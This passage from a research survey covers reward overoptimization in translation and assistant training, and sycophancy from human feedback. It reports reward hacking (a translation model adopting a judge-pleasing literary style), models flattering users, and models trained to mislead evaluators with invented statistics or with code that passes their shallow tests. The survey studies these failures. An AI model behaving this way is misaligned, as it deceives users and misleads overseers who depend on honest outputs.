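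Later work supports the general shape of the curves. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their experiment has the same limit, because a model again supplied the labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and similar methods. It replaced the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula still fitted the results.

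### Selection and training on one scale

KL divergence also makes it possible to put the translation experiments on the same scale. For best-of-n selection, the value comes from a short calculation. Let u be the share of a model's possible outputs that score lower than a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary sample. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs:

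KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral of n uⁿ⁻¹ log u equals −1/n. The result doesn't depend on the scorer, so a perfect scorer and a useless one give the same KL divergence.

The calculation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, however many samples the model draws, and this gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.2 nats for n = 8 and keeps growing with n.

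MBR decoding needs a different bound because a candidate's score depends on the other candidates. Any selection rule can only return one of the n samples, so it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed log n.

Training in rounds optimizes the score even harder. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) present *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs. They observe that taking the best of n outputs from a model that already produces best-of-n outputs is the same as taking the best of n² from the original model. If the imitation were perfect, twenty rounds of best-of-8 would therefore be equivalent to choosing the best of 8²⁰ outputs, or about a billion billion, from the original model.

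| Procedure | Candidates | Best-of-n formula (nats) | General bound, log n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of RAFT | 8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Ramos and colleagues' selection | 100 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Kovacs and colleagues' selection | 128 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 selection, English to Japanese | 1,024 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, largest selection | 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Twenty ideal rounds of best-of-8 | 8²⁰ | 40.6 | 41.6 |

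The last row gives an upper limit on the distance for an idealized version of the RAFT runs in which NLLB collapsed. It assumes that in every round the system learns to reproduce its best-of-8 outputs perfectly for any sentence. The real system trained on only 1,024 examples per round and learned them imperfectly, and some of its eight candidates were probably identical. The calculation also leaves out changes unrelated to the score, which training on so few examples can cause. Finding the actual distance would require measuring the trained system.

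Even so, a quarter of that ceiling would match the largest selection in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Translation researchers may have optimized only weakly when they selected outputs, but there is no good reason to assume they did when they trained on those outputs repeatedly.

### Why the same distance can carry different risks

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Changes in a policy's wording can add a lot of KL divergence without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change that adds little can alter its behavior a great deal. The two methods looked more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

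Comparing translation with chat is also hard because translations of a sentence vary less than chat responses do. If a model produces an output with probability p, making that output certain takes log(1/p) nats. For a short sentence whose best translation has a probability of 0.1, that is 2.3 nats. For a 300-word chat response in which each word had a 50% chance on average, it is about 208 nats. Ordinary translations therefore provide fewer distinct outputs to select from, which gives a flawed scorer fewer chances to pick a bad one. For the same reason, the best-of-n formula probably overstates the distance more for translation than for chat. How much more depends on how often each model produces the same output more than once, which researchers would have to measure on both tasks.

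Low variety gives less protection against rare outputs. In the earlier RAFT example, a flaw in one candidate in a thousand became dominant in four rounds. Making such an output certain takes a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and four ideal rounds of best-of-8 allow up to 8.3. A heading written in German instead of English needs to appear in only one candidate in a thousand for training to reinforce it. The danger at a given KL divergence therefore depends on how likely the policy was, before training, to produce the outputs the scorer misjudges most.

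### Whether reinforcement learning improved translation at all

Several years before these collapses, translation researchers worried about the opposite, that reinforcement learning hardly did anything. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU. The system's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

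A constant reward can have an effect because of how the algorithm, REINFORCE, works. It samples a word and changes the system's weights in proportion to

r × ∇ log P(y)

where r is the reward and P(y) is the probability of the sampled word y. With r fixed at 1, each sampled word becomes more probable. Averaged over every word the system might have sampled, the changes cancel out exactly. But training samples each context only a few times and mostly draws words that were already likely, so the likely words usually gain. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their experiment with the real reward, the average entropy of the system's next-word predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning that it had become more certain of its choices.

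Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The correct word had a reward of 2, the ten words the system initially favored had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the system was already nearly right.

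Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the earlier experiments had tested the method where there was little left to learn. They first trained two systems, one on the kind of text they would later use for reinforcement learning and the other on a different kind. They then applied reinforcement learning to both on the same sentences, with BLEU as the reward. The table shows BLEU scores on the test set.

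| Further training | Already trained on similar text | New to this kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, basic method | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, best variant of the basic method | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on human translations | – | 29.38 |

The reward mattered for the system facing new text. A constant reward made that system's predictions even more peaked than minimum risk training did but didn't improve BLEU, so more peaked predictions alone can't explain the improvements. Allowing negative rewards helped because training could then push the system away from bad outputs as well as towards good ones. Choshen and colleagues' result still looks right for a system trained further on familiar text, where Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found gains of little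 more than half a point. Reinforcement learning was less effective than ordinary training wherever human translations were available.

These experiments used BLEU as both the reward and the test, so even the large gains don't prove that readers would have preferred the translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that the developers of a 2016 system improved its BLEU score with reinforcement learning, but human evaluation didn't confirm the gains.

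A run that raises BLEU by 0.4 points is a weak test of the metric as a reward, so the lack of a serious failure in the older translation experiments is little evidence of what longer training would do. But weak optimization doesn't fully explain why those experiments avoided one. Yan and colleagues' systems were also small Transformers, trained with minimum risk training, and they still learned to answer with a hotel review. Their reward was a learned metric, whereas the older experiments used BLEU, which gives almost no credit to a text that shares no phrases with the reference.

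### Translation systems trained in 2025 and 2026

Recent translation systems are trained with much the same algorithms as assistants. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system from Google. Its researchers trained the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of general language models, first on example translations and then with reinforcement learning.

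The reward combined five scorers. Two were QE metrics, MetricX-24 and a language model trained to mark errors in the style of MQM. The third was chrF, which compared the output with a reference. The fourth was a language model that marked phrases a native speaker wouldn't use, and the fifth was a general reward model of the kind used for assistants. The two scorers that marked errors or unnatural phrases could penalize the marked text directly.

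This ensemble is more varied than most, but its parts are not fully independent. Most of the example translations came from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 128 candidates per text, and the candidate with the best MetricX score became the example. In the reinforcement learning stage, chrF used these translations as its references. MetricX therefore affected the reward both directly and through chrF, and it was also one of the two metrics in the automatic evaluation.

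Professional translators checked the results under MQM, in ten language directions. The table gives six of them, with lower scores better.

| Direction | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
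| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

After this training, the largest model beat the original Gemma in seven of the ten directions. It did about as well as the original in the two directions into German and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names but made fewer errors of other kinds. The evaluation doesn't separate the two stages of training, so the problem with names could have come from either.

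On average, the 12-billion-parameter version beat the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma on both metrics, scoring 3.60 against 4.04 on MetricX (lower is better) and 83.5 against 83.1 on COMET. But the translators rated it worse than the larger model in seven directions, better in two and equal in one. The metric averages cover 55 language pairs and different texts from those the translators rated, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, anyone who relied on the metrics would have concluded that the smaller model could replace the larger one, which would have been a mistake for most of these ten directions.

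In *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025) describe DeepTrans, a model that reasons before translating English literature into Chinese. They trained it from Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 600 steps, using 64 source texts per step and eight outputs per text, or about 307,000 outputs in all. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, scored each translation from 0 to 100 and awarded up to 40 more points for detailed reasoning. An output in the wrong format got 0. The reward eventually reached about 120 out of 140.

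Halfway through training, the model was writing in the style of classical Chinese literature. Where O. Henry called a note "rather short", it wrote that the note was brief but had told of a thousand tender feelings. CometKiwi scores had dropped sharply by then. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues used as an independent judge, still rated the translations above those from before training, so it may have shared some of DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Wang and colleagues regard the style as a bias of the reward model, because it doesn't suit every kind of literature and modern readers find it harder to follow.

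The model largely stopped using the style in the second half of training, and its CometKiwi score returned to about its initial level. When the judge used a three-point scale instead of a 100-point one, the model didn't recover. By the end of training, it translated a description of a woman coming home "elated" as rhyming verse that compared her smile to a flower against the sunset. Wang and colleagues think that a coarse scale hides small improvements. GRPO makes this worse because the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight outputs have the same score.

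Another experiment rewarded only the translation, and the model stopped reasoning altogether. When it was required to write at least ten tokens of reasoning, it produced generic remarks about understanding the sentence and translating it accurately.

DeepTrans shows that longer training doesn't always make reward hacking worse, at least over 600 steps. It also shows that judging a run by its final state is risky, since a developer who stopped at step 300 would have released the classical version.

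### How assistant training compares

Translation systems no longer clearly train for less time than the assistants in published academic experiments. DeepTrans produced nearly eight times as many outputs during training as the 40,000 in Chang and colleagues' assistant runs with BLEU, on a model of the same size. Liu and colleagues also used GRPO for WALAR, across more than a thousand translation directions. These comparisons provide little evidence about the largest commercial assistants, and counts of outputs don't measure how far training has moved a policy.

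The KL penalty doesn't measure how hard a score was optimized either. DeepTrans used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting model, not how far it moved. The main text of the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives neither a penalty nor a number of reinforcement learning steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty didn't raise the gold score, but it widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty in assistant training delays overoptimization without making the reward model harder to exploit.

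Failures in assistant training can also come early. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality under DPO and similar methods often began to fall before the policy had finished one pass through its training data. In course slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the usual pattern as a training reward that keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. He mentions long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. So translation systems have faced weaker optimization in selection and in much of the older reinforcement learning, but this is no longer a safe assumption about training.

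Assistant developers do have one advantage if they keep collecting human judgments. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies when a developer divides the same total distance into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With four stages, quality peaks at four times the distance, and the peak is four times as high. This is optimistic because it assumes every new reward model is as good as the first and the policy has as much room to improve each time. In *RIVAL*, for example, accuracy fell after the second retraining of the reward model.

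## When the rater is the user

Collecting new human judgments helps only if the judgments are sound. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' ratings to its training reward. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have disagreed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

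OpenAI began releasing the updated model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

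OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

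Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. The company chose to rely on the good test results over a few people's impressions.

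OpenAI could establish all of this from its own records, but it was less sure of the cause and called its explanation an early assessment. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not report in either explanation on a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, a comparison that would show how much that signal contributed. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a developer's checks can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that user ratings cause it.

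The A/B test didn't help because it relied on much the same judgments as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Pombal and colleagues found the same problem when researchers used COMET both to choose translations and to evaluate them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results were good. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction too. That might help, but the user would still be the judge, and users can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that never contradicts them.

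### A scorer's error and a faulty label

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the rating that a person with limited time gives. The training reward is an automatic prediction of the human reward. The difference between the training reward and the true one therefore has two parts:

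training − true = (training − human) + (human − true)

The first part is the scorer's error, and the second is the fault in the label. The whisky heading in German and the hotel review were scorer's errors, since anyone who compared them with the source would have rejected them. More labels, larger reward models and ensembles can all reduce the scorer's error, but not the fault in the label. Gao and colleagues left that fault out of their experiments by treating the gold model's score as correct.

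Suppose an honest critique of a user's business plan deserves 8 out of 10 but the user gives it 6, while empty praise deserves 3 but gets 8. A reward model that predicts 6 and 8 has predicted the user's ratings correctly, but a policy trained on it will learn to praise bad plans.

The label is wrong in this example because the response influenced the person who rated it. The praise raises the user's opinion of the plan, and therefore of the assistant, so they give a sincere thumbs-up. The reward model correctly learns that praise earns approval, and training makes praise more common. The next ratings then come from users who have received even more praise. In *RIVAL*, new labels for the current policy's output corrected the reward model, but here they would reinforce what it had already learned.

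A professional who compares a translation with its source has no such stake, because the translation isn't about them and the source stays the same whatever the translation claims. Translation raters can have faulty tastes, such as crowd workers' apparent preference for literal wording, but the translation doesn't create those tastes by pleasing them. Unlike translation systems, some assistants can also act on their surroundings, for example by running programs, so they could affect their scores in ways other than pleasing the rater.

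### How training magnifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when people slightly prefer agreement. They start from an idealized form of training that maximizes reward with a KL penalty. The resulting policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

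Suppose that 60% of the time, people choose a response that agrees with a user's false claim over one that corrects it. A Bradley–Terry reward model that predicts this rate perfectly will score the agreeing response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If all agreeing responses get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring responses. A policy that initially agreed 20% of the time will agree 65% of the time with β at 5 and 94% with β at 10, even though people preferred the correction 40% of the time and the reward model predicted that rate perfectly.

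The same formula implies that training makes agreement rarer if people choose the correction 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues add that a starting model confident in its own knowledge should show almost no effect, but this is true only when optimization is moderate. In the example above, a policy that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach 37% with β at 10.

They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. The correct responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The test can't show whether the agreeing responses scored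 higher because of faulty labels or the reward models' own errors, because nobody asked people to rate the same responses.

### Ratings from people who have been flattered

The most direct evidence that flattery affects the rater comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant a model that affirmed their actions or one that didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

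Participants who discussed their own dilemmas rated the affirming model's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Another 804 people, who read invented or borrowed dilemmas instead, also rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher. These experiments don't prove that the change in participants' judgment caused the higher ratings, since people may just enjoy agreement. The cause makes little difference for training, because a model trained on these ratings would be rewarded for flattery either way.

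Preference data collected for training show a weaker pattern. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd workers' choices published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the workers' choices from these features and was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, and being truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

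Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore classified users' claims by validity before measuring how much the responses agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

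| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally prefer flattery. The averages support this conclusion, but Chatbot Arena voters, who wrote the prompts themselves, preferred agreement most strongly when they had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The HH-RLHF workers, who were told to choose as if they had written the requests, showed little preference for agreement in such cases. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference for disagreement.

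Shapira and colleagues conjectured that labels would favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The bottom row fits that conjecture, but the row for contested factual claims doesn't. The three collections also differ in their responses and instructions, and some of the groups may contain little more than 100 pairs.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters who aren't the user can also approve bad responses. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with brief corrections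 favored the agreeing responses, because people wrote the corrections by hand, while each agreeing response was the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096.

Crowd workers also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show that independent raters can be persuaded of something false. This is a different problem from flattery, but it produces the same kind of faulty label.

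Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes this worse. Using PPO, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes per question, during which they could run their own tests.

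The table shows how often the evaluators judged an output wrongly and how often they accepted an incorrect one.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, reward model from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
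| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval went up although the outputs were barely more correct. In the middle row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. Evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, only the original model's program failed the evaluator's own tests, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%.

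When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In the programming experiment, however, the reward was two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences. The researchers chose these tests because evaluators tended to check programs that way, so the result shows what a policy can do once it has learned the raters' shortcuts. The Chatbot Arena experiment is closer to how developers train assistants.

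Having the passage in front of them didn't protect the evaluators who judged answers from being misled. Reading 5,000 tokens and checking an argument in three minutes is hard, whereas an MQM annotator compares about one sentence at a time. Translation raters seem harder to mislead because they have the skill and time to use the source.

### Sycophancy in newer models

The experiments by Sharma and Wen and their colleagues used models that are now several generations old. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on posts to a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

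Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. A language model graded the responses, and it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The range is good evidence that training on human feedback doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy, but it doesn't show how developers reduced it. Because the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, the results are also weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

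The same experiment offers some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a paragraph describing the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. The users were invented, and their profiles were probably neater than the scattered facts a real assistant stores.

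Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a judge that followed either one of these rubrics or a rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10.

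All 20 values gave a difference in the same direction, but the researchers had picked them because they were likely to do so. Randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.9%, so the rubrics explain only a little of this model's sycophancy.

Removing flattering examples from the training data may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became more sycophantic through DPO on pairs of responses from two other models. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so a developer checking whether the labels favored agreement would have found the opposite. The paper suggests that many examples each carried a faint trace of the sycophancy.

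### Correcting the reward

Developers can also penalize agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a corrected reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ A(x, y)

A is 1 if the response endorses a false claim by the user and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the 60% example, λ would be 0.41, which cancels the advantage the labels gave to agreeing responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

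The penalty depends on knowing which claims are false. The user's rating doesn't provide that information, so someone has to supply it, much as the source text does in translation. Calculating A also requires a detector, because agreement is often implied, and the detector will make mistakes that a policy can exploit. The correction therefore replaces a faulty label with possible detector errors, which is an improvement because people can find those errors and retrain the detector.

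As a simpler fix, Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to it. This version selected more truthful responses than the original did, but an ideal scorer would still have done much better. For the hardest misconceptions, they had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 responses to each prompt. The original reward model chose a sycophantic response for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a scorer that always ranked truthful responses highest.

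### When translation users do the rating

Translation labels can be faulty too. Most people who use a translation app can't read the source, so training the app on their thumbs-up ratings would often reward fluent mistranslations, like the wrong dose in the earlier example. A user who wrote the source text might even reward a translation for making the text sound more eloquent than it was.

Translation research has recorded few failures of this kind, partly because researchers rely so much on paid annotators, including professionals who can read both languages. That record is therefore too optimistic a guide to assistants trained on their own users' approval. Assistant developers could also hire independent experts, which would remove much of the difference for questions about tax or medicine. An expert rating advice about a quarrel or a business plan would have no stake in being flattered,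 but would usually know only the user's side of the story.
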